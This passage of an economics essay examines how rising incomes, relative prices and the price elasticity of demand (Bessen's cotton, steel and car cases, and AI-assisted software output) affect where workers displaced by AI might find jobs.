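None of this rules out saturation in single products, because a broad category can keep growing while each product in it saturates. Suppose nobody spends more than $500 a year on any one pastime, but people take up a new one with every extra $10,000 they spend. Total spending on entertainment then rises in a straight line, even though demand for bowling stops growing early on. An economist would find saturation in data on bowling but not in data on entertainment as a whole. This is the life cycle that Foellmi and Zweimüller described, and it fits the table above, where manufactured goods are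 a luxury in Tanzania and a necessity in the Netherlands.

The evidence that whole sectors grow steadily extends only to today's incomes. If average household spending grew tenfold from its 2025 level of $81,905, it would be about five times what the average household in the richest fifth spends now.

### Narrower categories

Three sectors are too few to forecast jobs, since "services" covers both landlords and nurses. In *Has Consumption Inequality Mirrored Income Inequality?*, Aguiar and Bils (2013) divided American household spending into 20 categories and estimated an elasticity for each from the surveys of 1994 to 1996. They made each estimate twice, once with income as the instrument and once using a household's spending in the first half of the year to predict its spending in the second half.

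The two methods agree closely, with elasticities of 0.37 and 0.47 for food at home, 1.33 and 1.32 for restaurant meals, and 0.92 and 0.93 for housing. Entertainment, excluding durable goods such as televisions, has an elasticity of 1.74 with the income instrument. Domestic services and education are also luxuries. Tobacco has a negative elasticity, so people buy less of it as they get richer.

The result for housing matters most because housing is the largest item in the budget, at 33.9 percent in 2025. When households spend their gains on better homes and locations, the money goes to builders, landlords and previous owners. Comin and colleagues also separated housing from other services but got a different answer. Their income parameter for housing is about 1.9, which implies an elasticity of roughly 1.3, slightly above that of other services, although the difference is not statistically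 significant. In the 39-country panel, finance, insurance and real estate was the most income-elastic of nine sectors, so rising demand for services does not necessarily mean rising demand for personal attention.

More recent figures allow a cruder check. Imas cites the 2022 survey, in which the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest, and argues that the ratios are much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) reported that the poorest fifth spent $35,046 in 2024 and the richest $150,342, again a ratio of 4.3. For most categories, each group's 2024 spending can be calculated from the dollar and percentage changes the Bureau published. For instance, entertainment spending by the richest fifth fell by $238, or 3.0 percent, to about $7,700. The exact figures for the richest fifth's education spending and the poorest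 fifth's grocery spending come from the *Expenditures* series in FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

To serve as a benchmark, the official total should exclude "personal insurance and pensions", which is mostly Social Security taxes and retirement saving. The richest fifth put about $27,700 into this category and the poorest fifth less than about $1,000. Excluding it lowers the ratio of the richest fifth's total spending to the poorest fifth's from 4.3 to about 3.6.

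| Spending in 2024 | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth | Ratio | Rough elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food at home | $3,843 | $9,400 | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| Health care paid by the household | $3,400 | $10,000 | 3.0 | 0.85 |
| Everything except insurance and pensions | $34,300 | $122,700 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| Dining out | $1,700 | $7,500 | 4.5 | 1.20 |
| Education | $830 | $4,492 | 5.4 | 1.35 |
| Entertainment | $1,300 | $7,700 | 5.8 | 1.40 |

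The last column is the logarithm of each ratio divided by the logarithm of the ratio for total spending. Imas is right about the direction, but spending on dining out is not much more unequal than total spending. The categories are also imperfect measures of spending on human service. Entertainment includes televisions and pet food as well as concert tickets, so we can infer little about live performance from its figure of 1.40.

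The rough elasticities are closer to one than those of Aguiar and Bils, partly because richer households are larger. Larger households buy more groceries, which makes food look less like a necessity than it is. Aguiar and Bils's adjusted estimates are better for this reason, although they are three decades old.

Underreporting can distort even careful survey estimates. Aguiar and Bils found that the spending households reported, excluding health care, fell from 86 percent of the national accounts total in 1980–82 to 66 percent in 2008–10. They concluded that high-income households increasingly underreport. Suppose a rich group spends three times as much as a poor one but reports only 80 percent of its purchases in every category, while the poor group reports everything. The reported gap in total spending shrinks to 2.4 times. A true elasticity of 1.33 for restaurants is then estimated as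 1.41, and a true 0.37 for groceries as 0.21. Such errors push estimates away from one, so they exaggerate both how saturated necessities are and how fast luxuries will grow.

### Health care, the hardest case

Where displaced workers could go depends heavily on whether rising incomes drive the growth of health care. The simple evidence conflicts. Health care grew from 5 percent of US national income in 1960 to 18 percent in 2009, and comparisons between countries usually give income elasticities above one. Comparisons between individuals give small or even negative elasticities, since ill health lowers people's earnings and insurance pays most of the bills.

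There is a good theoretical argument for calling health care a luxury. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones pointed out that each additional car or television adds less to a year of life, while spending on health can buy more years in which to enjoy everything else. On this view, societies should choose to spend a growing share of income on health as they get richer. Hall and Jones predicted that careful research on detailed data would find income elasticities above one.

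*Income and Health Spending* (Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2013) uses oil prices to estimate how income affects health spending. When oil became expensive in the 1970s, incomes rose faster in parts of the American South with large oil reserves than in parts without them, and the reverse happened when the price fell. World oil prices have no obvious effect on how much hospital care people in a particular Texas county need, so if health spending rose and fell with oil income, the change in income was the likely cause.

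Acemoglu and colleagues compared 99 local economies in 16 southern states from 1970 to 1990. Between 1970 and 1980, rising oil prices increased incomes by about 3.6 percent more in areas with one standard deviation more oil. Oil booms also attract young workers, who rarely go to the hospital, so the researchers adjusted each area's population for how much hospital care people of each age normally use.

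"Income and Health Spending: Evidence from Oil Price Shocks" estimates an income elasticity of 0.72 for hospital spending, with an upper 95 percent confidence limit of 1.13. Without the oil instrument, the same data give an elasticity of about zero. Other ways of adjusting for population give 0.67 and 0.80. Even at 1.13, rising income explains no more than half a percentage point of the 11-point increase in health care's share of the economy between 1960 and 2005.

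If incomes double and health care starts at 18 percent of income, its share falls to about 15 percent with an elasticity of 0.72 and rises to about 20 percent with an elasticity of 1.13. Which elasticity is more plausible depends mainly on effects that local data can't capture. When a whole country or the whole rich world gets richer, companies have more reason to invent treatments and governments may expand insurance, but an oil boom in Louisiana has little effect on either.

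Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this gap but offer some evidence that it is small. If state policy and the spread of technology amplified the effect of income, the elasticity should be higher in larger areas, but it was 0.55 for whole states, lower than for local economies. This is evidence against a large effect of state policy, but it doesn't show what happens when income growth everywhere leads to new drugs. They also stress that their estimate reflects American institutions as well as what people want, so it doesn't directly refute Hall and Jones.

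For a forecast, an income elasticity of health care demand between 0.7 and 1.1 is reasonable, and a forecast that uses a higher number should specify which inventions or policies would produce it. Rising income alone does not explain the growth of health care so far. Aging, wider insurance, new treatments and slow productivity growth may also have contributed, and AI could affect each differently.

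### More spending without more jobs

The oil study also shows why forecasting jobs from the income elasticity of spending can be misleading. When local incomes rose by 10 percent, hospital payrolls rose by about 9 percent, but the number of hospital employees showed no detectable increase (the estimated elasticity was 0.04, with a standard error of 0.22). Registered nurses, who have more training than licensed practical nurses, rose by about 3 percentage points as a share of nurses. Hospitals did not admit more patients.

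So the extra money paid for better-qualified staff, higher wages or both. Economists call hiring better-qualified staff quality upgrading, and it is common wherever richer customers buy a better version of the same thing. A couple who switch from a $40 dinner to a $400 one spend ten times as much, but they don't need ten times as many cooks and waiters. The extra money may go to more expensive ingredients, a better-paid chef and higher rent.

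This can be very good for workers already in the sector, but for someone displaced from another industry it means fewer openings than the spending figures suggest, and those openings require more training. The employment estimate is too imprecise to exclude an elasticity of about 0.4, and it covers only hospitals over two decades. Still, it is one of the few direct measures of how higher incomes affect hiring, and the central estimate is close to zero.

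Public provision creates a different error, because households in the Consumer Expenditure Survey report the insurance premiums and medical bills they pay themselves but not what the government, employers or insurers pay for them. As a result, health care is only 7.9 percent of household spending in the survey, less than half its share of the economy. The poorest fifth includes many people on Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance programs for the poor and the old, so the $3,400 it reports spending on health care covers a small part of the care it receives.

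The same problem is worse for education. The survey's elasticity describes private purchases such as college tuition, which make up 1.9 percent of household spending. Taxes pay the salaries of most American schoolteachers, so the number of teachers a richer country hires depends on how voters and legislatures decide to spend tax revenue, which no household survey measures.

### Household gaps as forecasts

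If today's average household becomes as rich as today's richest fifth, it won't necessarily spend as they do. Assuming that it will is the most tempting mistake, because the table of spending by income group seems to show how spending changes as households get richer.

The income elasticity of demand for health care is near zero between individuals, about 0.7 between growing and shrinking local economies, and above one between countries. Each comparison holds different things fixed. Individuals in one town share the same hospitals and often the same insurance rules, while countries differ in medical technology, wages and policies as well as income. A comparison can forecast future demand only if it resembles the future in these respects.

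Competition for position causes a further gap. Some of what rich families spend on education buys a place ahead of other families. If every family's income doubled, all of them could bid more for the same university places. Tuition might then rise a lot while the number of teachers hardly changed, or families might stop competing. We can't tell which would happen from the difference in spending between two families today. Nor do we know whether ordinary people will want what today's rich want, given the new goods that will exist by then.

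Despite these limits, the estimates can give a sense of scale. In 2025 the average household spent $4,142 on dining out and $4,084 on entertainment, together 10 percent of its total spending. If total spending doubled, prices stayed fixed, and the elasticities were those Aguiar and Bils estimated (1.33 for dining out and 1.74 for entertainment), the household would spend about $10,400 on dining out and $13,600 on entertainment, or 14.7 percent of the new total. That is probably an overestimate, because the 1.74 excludes durable goods in the entertainment category and the survey errors described above tend to exaggerate luxuries.

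So a doubling of living standards moves something like 5 percent of spending into the two categories, before allowing for quality upgrading. At 2 percent growth a year, that doubling would take 35 years. Income growth alone would therefore reabsorb workers from a declining industry slowly. If AI displaced people quickly, reabsorbing them would also require rising relative prices or new kinds of work.

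Comin, Danieli and Mestieri (2026), in *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization*, found that as people get richer, they favor sectors that employ many high- and low-skilled workers and fewer middle-skilled ones. In their model, changes in household income between 1980 and 2016 account for 26 percent of the increase in the share of hours worked by high-skilled workers and 51 percent of the increase for low-skilled workers. These income changes also account for 42 percent of the rise in high-skilled workers' relative wages and 210 percent of the rise for low-skilled workers, which means other forces were pushing low-skilled workers' relative wages down.

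Richer customers create demand for surgeons and restaurant staff, but neither job is an easy move for a middle-income office worker, such as a bookkeeper or claims processor, whose work AI takes over. If AI also automates much of the high-paid professional work, the jobs that rising incomes support could be mostly lower-paid ones.

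## Separate the effect of higher incomes from that of lower prices

Spending moves toward services partly because people get richer and partly because services become more expensive relative to other things. The two causes look alike in past data but lead to different forecasts. If rising incomes caused most of this shift, spending can keep moving toward nurses, tutors and waiters even if machines make those services cheaper as fast as everything else. If relative prices caused most of it, the shift depends on human services staying harder to automate than the rest of the economy.

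Imas relies on the effect of higher incomes. He argues that the relational sector would grow even if automation advanced at similar rates in every sector, because richer households want to spend more of their money there. His main evidence is the work of Comin and colleagues.

Automation has both effects at once. When it makes clothes cheaper, their price falls relative to that of haircuts, which is a price effect. People also have more money left for other things, which economists count as an income effect. So a finding that income effects dominated means that technology mattered mostly by making people richer overall, not that it mattered little.

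### What "over 73%" measures

Comin and colleagues use the demand equation they estimated on 39 countries to predict the ratio of employment between two sectors. After removing lasting differences between countries, they measure the variation in the price term and in the income term, each as a percentage of the variation in their sum.

| Share of the predicted variation within countries | Agriculture relative to manufacturing | Services relative to manufacturing |
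|---|---|---|
| Income effects alone, all countries | 98% | 84% |
| Price effects alone, all countries | 2% | 27% |
| Price effects alone, OECD countries | 13% | 36% |

The two figures for services add up to 111 percent because the price and income terms partly offset each other. To get a single number, Comin and colleagues subtract the 27 percent for prices from 100, which leaves 73 percent for income, the lower of the two possible answers. Income's share of the shift out of agriculture is higher still, so they report "over 73%".

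Imas attributes "over 75%" of the observed patterns of structural change to higher incomes. That wording matches the abstract of a 2019 draft by Comin and colleagues, but the draft's introduction correctly describes the figure as a share of the reallocation that the model predicts. The difference is large, because the predicted movement within countries equals only about 35 percent of the total variation in the ratio of services to manufacturing employment.

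Between 1950 and 2000, American services grew from 1.2 to 2.5 times the size of manufacturing, while real consumption rose 2.9-fold by the paper's index. With the parameters used in the decomposition, that rise in consumption would have increased the ratio of services to manufacturing by only about 8 percent. With the parameters from American household surveys, it would have increased the ratio by roughly two thirds, which is much closer to the actual increase.

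The split also depends on the gap between the income parameters of services and manufacturing, which is measured imprecisely. The decomposition uses a gap of 0.17. If the true gap were 0.07, the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval, and nothing else changed, price effects alone would account for about 74 percent of the predicted shift toward services and income effects for about 39 percent. Income effects were larger when Comin and colleagues inferred real consumption from spending on agriculture or services instead of manufactures, or from all three. The share of the shift toward services attributed to prices then fell to between 8 and 16 percent.

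For a rich country, the OECD figures are probably the better guide. Comin and colleagues suggest that price effects look larger in OECD countries partly because statistical agencies there measure prices better. If so, poor price data lead to underestimates of the price effect in the other countries. The 98 percent for agriculture matters even less for the United States, which has few farm workers left to move.

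### Boppart's even split

Boppart (2014), in *Structural Change and the Kaldor Facts in a Growth Model*, concludes that income and price effects were about equally important in the United States. Boppart (2013), a draft of the same paper, gives the figures behind this conclusion. Between 1946 and 2011, the share of consumer spending that went to goods fell about 1.0 percent a year. Spending per person, measured by how many services it could buy, rose 1.6 percent a year, and goods became 1.6 percent a year cheaper relative to services.

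Boppart estimates from household surveys that 1 percent more spending lowers the share spent on goods by 0.22 percent. Spending grew 1.6 percent a year, which explains 1.6 × 0.22, or about 0.35 percentage points, of the 1 percent annual decline in the goods share. He attributes the remaining 0.65 points to the falling relative price of goods. But cheaper goods also make households richer, so part of that 0.65 is an income effect. After this correction, price effects account for 44 percent of the shift in 1946, when goods took about 60 percent of spending, and 53 percent in 2011, when they took 34 percent. As the goods share falls further, cheaper goods enrich households less, and the portion of the shift due to price effects approaches 65 percent.

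Boppart estimates the income effect directly from 441,779 quarterly household records, and it is clearly too small to explain the whole shift in spending from goods to services. Income alone would explain the shift only if the income elasticity for goods were 0.375, but he finds about 0.78. He attributes the rest to prices, so the price effect would also include anything else that moved spending from goods to services, such as an aging population.

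Comin and colleagues trace the disagreement mainly to the assumed response to prices. In Boppart's model, unlike nonhomothetic CES, the elasticity of substitution changes with the make-up of the budget, and his estimates imply that it rose from about 0.3 in 1946 to 0.5 in 2011. Comin and colleagues generated artificial data for countries whose households followed nonhomothetic CES, then analyzed the data with both models. With Boppart's type of model, they attributed four times as much of the variation to prices as with nonhomothetic CES. Sector definitions matter less, since their own price share was 26 percent when they looked at the United States alone and merged agriculture with manufacturing, as Boppart does.

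The formulas give different results for the same simulated data, but the simulation does not show which one describes real households. If people behave as Boppart assumes, nonhomothetic CES may well understate price effects.

### Spending or value added

The answer can also depend on what researchers measure. Boppart looks at what households buy, and Comin and colleagues look mainly at where people work. Herrendorf and colleagues compared two measures using American data for 1947 to 2010. The first, final spending, counts a cotton shirt as a manufactured good. The second, value added, splits the shirt's price among the farm that grew the cotton, the factory that made the shirt and the shop that sold it.

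When consumption is measured as final spending, income effects dominate. Herrendorf and colleagues' model still reproduced most of the shift toward services when they let total spending grow as it did but froze relative prices at their 1947 level. When they let only prices change, the spending shares moved in the wrong direction. Prices matter far more when consumption is measured as value added. Services became much more expensive relative to manufacturing, but the ratio of their quantities hardly changed in six decades. The estimated elasticity of substitution is about zero, compared with 0.85 for final spending. Income effects still play a part, since prices alone cannot reproduce the whole shift.

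Most of the difference between the final-spending and value-added results comes from how food is classified. In final-spending data, groceries, a necessity, count as agriculture, and restaurant meals, a luxury, count as services. In value-added data, the farm produce in both counts as agriculture, which mixes the necessity with the luxury and weakens the income effect. The demand formula may also matter. Herrendorf and colleagues use a relative of Stone–Geary, in which income effects fade as incomes rise, while Comin and colleagues, using a different formula, still find strong income effects in value-added data.

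Both measures are valid, but value added corresponds more closely to jobs, since people work for a farm, a factory or a shop, while household surveys record final spending. Herrendorf and colleagues warn against combining preferences estimated from one measure with production data from the other. A forecaster makes this mistake by applying a survey elasticity directly to an industry's output.

### The nominal-versus-real test

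A simple test can rule out the view that prices alone explain the shift in spending toward services. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5, income has no effect on how people divide their budgets, and services become twice as expensive relative to goods. Spending on services relative to goods then rises by 41 percent, but the quantity of services relative to goods falls by 29 percent. If only prices mattered, the nominal ratio of services to goods (measured in current prices) and the real ratio (measured in constant prices) would therefore move in opposite directions, whereas an income effect favoring services would raise both.

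In the cross-country data, Comin and colleagues report a correlation between nominal and real ratios of 0.96 for agriculture relative to manufacturing and 0.87 for services relative to manufacturing. Their model produces 0.94 and 0.71. This is good evidence for the model, because they did not use these correlations to estimate it.

The American evidence is more mixed. Boppart points out that the quantity of services rose relative to goods even as goods became relatively cheaper, which a model with a constant elasticity and no income effects cannot reproduce. But his goods include food, for which demand grows slowly. In the final-spending data of Herrendorf and colleagues, the quantity of manufactured goods grew faster than that of services, as a price effect alone would predict. So the test clearly shows income effects in the move away from food, but prices may still play a large role in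 the move from manufactures to services.

### Shifts within services

Goods make up only about a fifth of the American economy, so most future reallocation will happen between services. *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) divides 37 service industries into two groups. Between 1947 and 2019, output per unit of labor grew by 2.35 percent a year in the "progressive" group, which includes telecommunications and retail trade, and by 0.33 percent a year in the "stagnant" group, which includes hospitals, schools, restaurants and law firms. The groups do not divide neatly by human contact, since performing arts and social assistance are in the progressive group and real estate is in the stagnant one.

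Stagnant services are luxuries, with an income elasticity of 1.06 to 1.18 in household surveys, against 1.01 to 1.07 for progressive services. But people also substitute between the two groups. Until about 1970, the price of stagnant services and spending on them both rose relative to progressive services. After that, their relative price rose faster, but relative spending on them leveled off. If buyers could not easily switch, relative spending would have risen faster too. Duernecker and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 1.03 between the two groups, against 0.27 between goods and services as a whole.

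Duernecker and colleagues also prove that when this elasticity is above one and productivity growth in stagnant services is below a certain threshold, the stagnant share of spending on services eventually shrinks toward zero, however strong the income effect. They find this reassuring because it means slow-growing services cannot drag the whole economy's growth down to zero, but it is bad news for people hoping to find work in those services.

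An elasticity of substitution of 1.03 is so close to one that the process would take centuries. Suppose stagnant services start with 60 percent of spending on services, real consumption rises tenfold, and progressive services become ten times cheaper relative to stagnant ones. With the parameters of Duernecker and colleagues, the stagnant share rises to 64 percent. With an elasticity of 2, which may better describe the choice between a human tutor and a software tutor, it falls to 16 percent.

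Stagnant services made up 59 percent of American service value added in 1947, and Duernecker and colleagues project nearly the same share, 60 percent, for 2089. Their share of service employment kept rising after their share of value added leveled off, which is better news for displaced workers. The American pattern does not hold everywhere, since Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) find that some stagnant service industries expanded strongly in Europe.

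### Services that households do not buy

The service sector can grow without any change in what households buy, for example when a factory closes its accounting office and hires an accounting firm. Studies that infer demand from employment or output usually attribute the growth of services to households' choices. *Whose Households?* (Gan, 2026) tests that assumption by tracing service output in 76 economies from 1995 to 2022 through supply chains to its final users.

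Domestic households supported 55 percent of market services in the median economy in 1995 and 50 percent in 2018. Market services exclude public administration, education and health, so these figures largely leave out nurses and teachers. Gan attributes about 73 percent of the growth in the service share between those years to changes in how firms produce and in what investors and foreign customers buy. The match with Comin and colleagues' figure is a coincidence. This accounting does not separate income effects from price effects, but it suggests that much of what looks like a taste for services was a change in how businesses organize their work.

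Gan also finds that the service share understates how strongly household demand responds to income, because the service content of what households buy rises faster than the share of services in the economy as countries get richer. Models based on the service share may therefore make the income effect for households too weak, and they overstate how much of the growth of services comes from households. Accounting and logistics firms that sell to other businesses gain little from any taste for human company, because their customers mostly want the work done cheaply.

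### A forecast with and without relative price changes

We can't assume that the past split between income and price effects will hold in an economy with advanced AI, because it depends on how much incomes and prices happened to change. Under the decomposition's parameters, a 1 percent change in the relative price of services moves spending about as much as a 6 percent change in real consumption. Income effects still dominated because real consumption varied about ten times as much as relative prices, measured in logarithms, and AI could change that ratio.

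The example economy initially spends 70 percent of its budget on services and 30 percent on manufactured goods, and its real consumption then rises tenfold. The first column uses the parameters from Comin and colleagues' model simulations, and the second uses their estimates from American households.

| Price of services relative to goods | Services' share, simulation parameters | Services' share, household estimates |
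|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (equal automation) | 75% | 88% |
| Three times as high | 84% | 94% |
| Ten times as high | 90% | 97% |

The first row is the case Imas describes, in which automation advances equally everywhere. He is right that spending still moves toward services, but the shift ranges from 5 to 18 percentage points depending on the estimates. With the simulation parameters, most of the shift in the last row comes from services staying expensive.

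The change in the first row would also take a long time. Real consumption takes about 116 years to rise tenfold at 2 percent growth and 24 years at 10 percent. With the simulation parameters and equal automation, services' share of spending would rise by about one percentage point every 25 years at 2 percent growth and every five years at 10 percent.

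## Test whether a cheaper product adds or removes jobs in its own industry

The forecasts so far follow spending as it moves from one sector to another. Some workers never have to change sectors, because their own industry grows when its product gets cheaper. American cotton mills, steelworks and car plants added jobs for decades while machines reduced the labor needed to make each yard of cloth, ton of steel and car. Later, the same kind of progress eliminated most of the jobs in textiles and steel. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from more than 300,000 to 16,000 in mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth, and from more than 500,000 to 100,000 in steelworks.

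In *Automation and Jobs* (2017), the economist James Bessen attributes both halves of this history to a change in the price elasticity of demand. Demand was elastic when the products were expensive and few people could afford much of them, and its elasticity fell toward zero once most buyers had what they wanted.

### The rule for jobs

Let A be output per worker, L the number of workers and w the wage. The industry makes A × L units. If firms compete and labor is their only cost, the price p equals w ÷ A. When buyers want D(p) units at that price,

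L = D(p) ÷ A

A one percent rise in output per worker lowers the price by one percent, and demand rises by ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity. But each unit now takes one percent less labor. For small changes, then,

percentage change in workers = (ε − 1) × percentage change in output per worker

Employment grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units, and new machinery halves both the labor per unit and the price. If buyers now want 300 units, the industry needs 150 workers. If they want 120 units, it needs only 60 workers, even though it sells 20 percent more than before. The price elasticity of demand is about 1.6 in the first case and 0.26 in the second.

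The elasticity threshold of one applies only when the price falls as fast as labor per unit. If wages are 60 percent of costs and the other costs per unit stay the same, halving the labor lowers the price by only 30 percent. The industry has to sell twice as much to keep all its workers, which requires an elasticity of about 1.9. A company with few competitors may also keep the savings as profit instead of lowering its price.

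### Why demand weakens as the price falls

Bessen's explanation starts from an idea of the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value some uses of a thing more than others. If stone gets cheaper, its existing buyers save money, and others start using it in place of brick or to pave roads. In the early 1800s, Bessen notes, the average American adult had one set of clothing. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets, and people also used the cheaper cloth for curtains and upholstery.

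Suppose one lists every possible use of cloth, with the most that anyone would pay for it. Buyers purchase cloth for each use that is worth more to them than the price. If F(p) is the fraction of potential demand worth less than p, and f(p) is the density of uses worth almost exactly p, then

D(p) = 1 − F(p), as a share of the saturation level

ε = p × f(p) ÷ [1 − F(p)]

The numerator of the second formula measures the uses that a small price cut would make worthwhile, and the denominator measures the uses that buyers already pay for. At a high price the denominator is tiny, so a small cut raises demand by a large percentage. At a low price buyers already pay for nearly every use, so a further cut adds few.

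Bessen assumes these values follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. The table uses his estimate of the spread for cotton (a standard deviation of 1.29 in logarithms) to show what happens at different stages when labor and price halve again.

| Demand already met, as a share of saturation | Price elasticity | Extra cloth bought if the price halves | Change in workers needed |
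|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 | +268% | +84% |
| 10% | 1.4 | +128% | +14% |
| 24% | 1.0 | +80% | −10% |
| 50% | 0.6 | +41% | −30% |
| 90% | 0.15 | +7% | −46% |

Jobs start to disappear long before demand for cloth is saturated. In the middle row, demand has reached only a quarter of its ceiling and buyers buy 80 percent more cloth at the lower price, yet the mills need fewer people.

The turning point depends on how much buyers differ in how they value the product. With Bessen's estimates, the price elasticity of demand falls to one when cotton reaches about 24 percent of saturation, steel about 52 percent and cars about 70 percent. Buyers differed least in how they valued cars, so a given price cut brought in many of them, and car employment grew faster than cotton employment although productivity grew more slowly. These figures are per person, and a growing population adds buyers at every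 price, which delays the peak in the number of workers.

Bessen proves that normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform distributions all produce this rise and fall, but not every pattern of demand does. If each halving of the price increased use by the same proportion, the elasticity would never fall, and an industry that began by adding jobs would keep adding them.

### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen measured demand per person as American production plus net imports, counted in yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, and numbers of cars and trucks. He did not adjust for quality. His main equation uses only output per hour of work to predict demand.

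| Product | Years | Growth in output per hour | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton and synthetic cloth | 1820–1995 | 2.9% a year | 2.13 (in 1810) | 0.02 | 0.993 |
| Steel | 1860–1982 | 2.4% a year | 3.49 | 0.16 | 0.982 |
| Cars and trucks | 1910–2007 | 1.4% a year | 6.77 | 0.15 | 0.984 |

Bessen dates the peak in car employment to nearly a century after the peak in textile employment, and he sees this as evidence that each industry follows its own cycle. Fabricant's (1942) *Employment during Stages of Industrial Growth and Decline*, a chapter of a study of American factories from 1899 to 1939, had already described how jobs surge when a new product, such as the electric motor, succeeds, and how job growth slows as the industry matures.

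The excellent fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because demand and productivity both changed smoothly for a century. A simple quadratic curve with no theory behind it fits cotton and steel nearly as well (adjusted R² of 0.98 for both, and 0.90 for cars). The more convincing result is that both methods show demand responding less as productivity rises.

Neither separates falling prices from everything else that was changing. Bessen argues that prices mattered more than income, because between 1810 and 2011 American income per person rose thirtyfold while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold. The economic historian Robert Zevin attributed the early boom in cotton mainly to the growing population of the West. But as Bessen points out in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Zevin also guessed that the price elasticity began at about 2.5, so the two agree on the elasticity,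 which is what matters here.

Some of the early growth also came from displacing other producers. Factory cloth replaced cloth that families made at home, and steel rails replaced iron ones. Production of carriages and buggies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921 as people bought cars. The high elasticities are right for predicting employment in car plants, but counting only the new jobs there overstates the gain to workers as a whole, because some carriage makers lost their jobs.

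Later job losses also had more than one cause. Bessen's model accounts for 71 percent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011 and 80 percent of the steel jobs, but only 35 percent of the textile jobs lost after 1995. He attributes most of the rest of those later textile losses to the collapse of American clothing manufacturers under foreign competition. A forecaster who attributed all the recent losses to saturated demand would have underestimated the elasticity.

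### What faster progress changes

Textile and steel productivity grew at similar rates in the nineteenth century, when employment was rising, and in the late twentieth, when it was falling. The speed of automation therefore determined how quickly employment changed, not whether it rose or fell. If demand is elastic, faster automation means faster hiring.

But faster progress also uses up unmet demand sooner. Under Bessen's estimates for cotton, the price has to fall to about an eighth of its starting level for demand to rise from 1 percent to 24 percent of saturation. At cotton's historical rate of progress, that takes about 73 years. If AI halved the cost of a service every year, it would take three years, and people who trained for the growing industry could arrive after employment there had peaked.

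Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand*, limits his forecast to the next 10 or 20 years for two reasons. He suggests that demand for many financial and health services may be elastic now and saturate later. The rule also assumes that machines make workers more productive without replacing them entirely. Once software does the whole job, growing demand for the product creates no jobs in that occupation.

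Bessen (2017) looked for the same pattern with computers, using 227 American industries from 1984 to 2007. He expected demand to be less elastic in manufacturing, where prices had been falling for two centuries. In his simplest comparison, computer use was associated with a loss of about 3 percent of employment a year in manufacturing and a gain of about 1 percent a year elsewhere. The difference between the two is statistically significant, but the gain outside manufacturing is not, and it turns into a loss when he compares each industry only with itself over time. So computers did relatively more harm to jobs where demand was probably closer to saturation, but it is less clear whether they added jobs anywhere.

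### Software

AI has cut labor the most in software, which also has the best records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

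Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases (finished versions for others to use) rose by only 30 percent.

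The rule's result depends heavily on which of these counts as the product. If it is commits, each takes 64 percent less labor than before, and demand would have to grow 2.8-fold to keep every developer employed. If it is releases, each takes 23 percent less labor, and demand would have to grow by 30 percent. Releases are the better measure because customers don't buy commits.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code is of little use without extra reviewing. By their estimates, even unlimited output at one stage would raise output at the next by at most about 59 percent. This bottleneck limits the gains from AI, but for now it also protects jobs. As agents take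 over reviewing, labor per release will fall further, and demand will have to grow more to keep the same number of people employed.

The evidence on demand comes from app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

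Measured by downloads, the response to cheaper software looks like zero, which is what saturation would produce. Demirer and colleagues don't conclude that demand is saturated, because the new apps could be worse, or good ones could be taking longer to find. Downloads are also a poor measure of price elasticity here, because many phone apps were already free and cheaper production couldn't lower their price.

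App store data also leave out business and internal software, a gap Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, and this is where unmet demand is most likely. A wholesaler with 20 employees may never have been able to afford its own inventory system. If AI makes one affordable, the wholesaler is like the family buying its second set of clothes, but the system never appears in an app store. Companies may also use AI to build such tools themselves and pay no software firm, the reverse of what happened when families stopped weaving at home and bought cloth instead.

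AI can't change an industry's prices and employment much while few of its workers use it, however large the effect on each user. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) found uneven use of AI among programmers and estimated that it had raised code contributions by only 3.6 percent. That estimate predates the widespread use of coding agents. By early 2026, one agent, Claude Code, was signing more than 5 percent of all public commits on GitHub.

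Employers will see the question as a choice about teams. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports Demirer's advice to make development teams smaller. A company can then keep all its developers by forming more teams and taking on more projects. This works only if customers will pay for the extra projects, so the app stores are a reason for caution about consumer software. The elasticity of demand for business software is still unknown.

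### Translation, books and legal work

On online freelance platforms, demand for writing, translation and other skills that AI easily replaces has fallen by 20 to 50 percent, according to the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed. The fall is more likely to come from clients using software for work they once gave to a person than from a limit on how much translation people need. The platforms count only jobs posted for people, so their figures leave out everything that clients translate by machine.

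For such products the rule needs another term:

workers = quantity bought × fraction that still involves a person × labor per unit in that fraction

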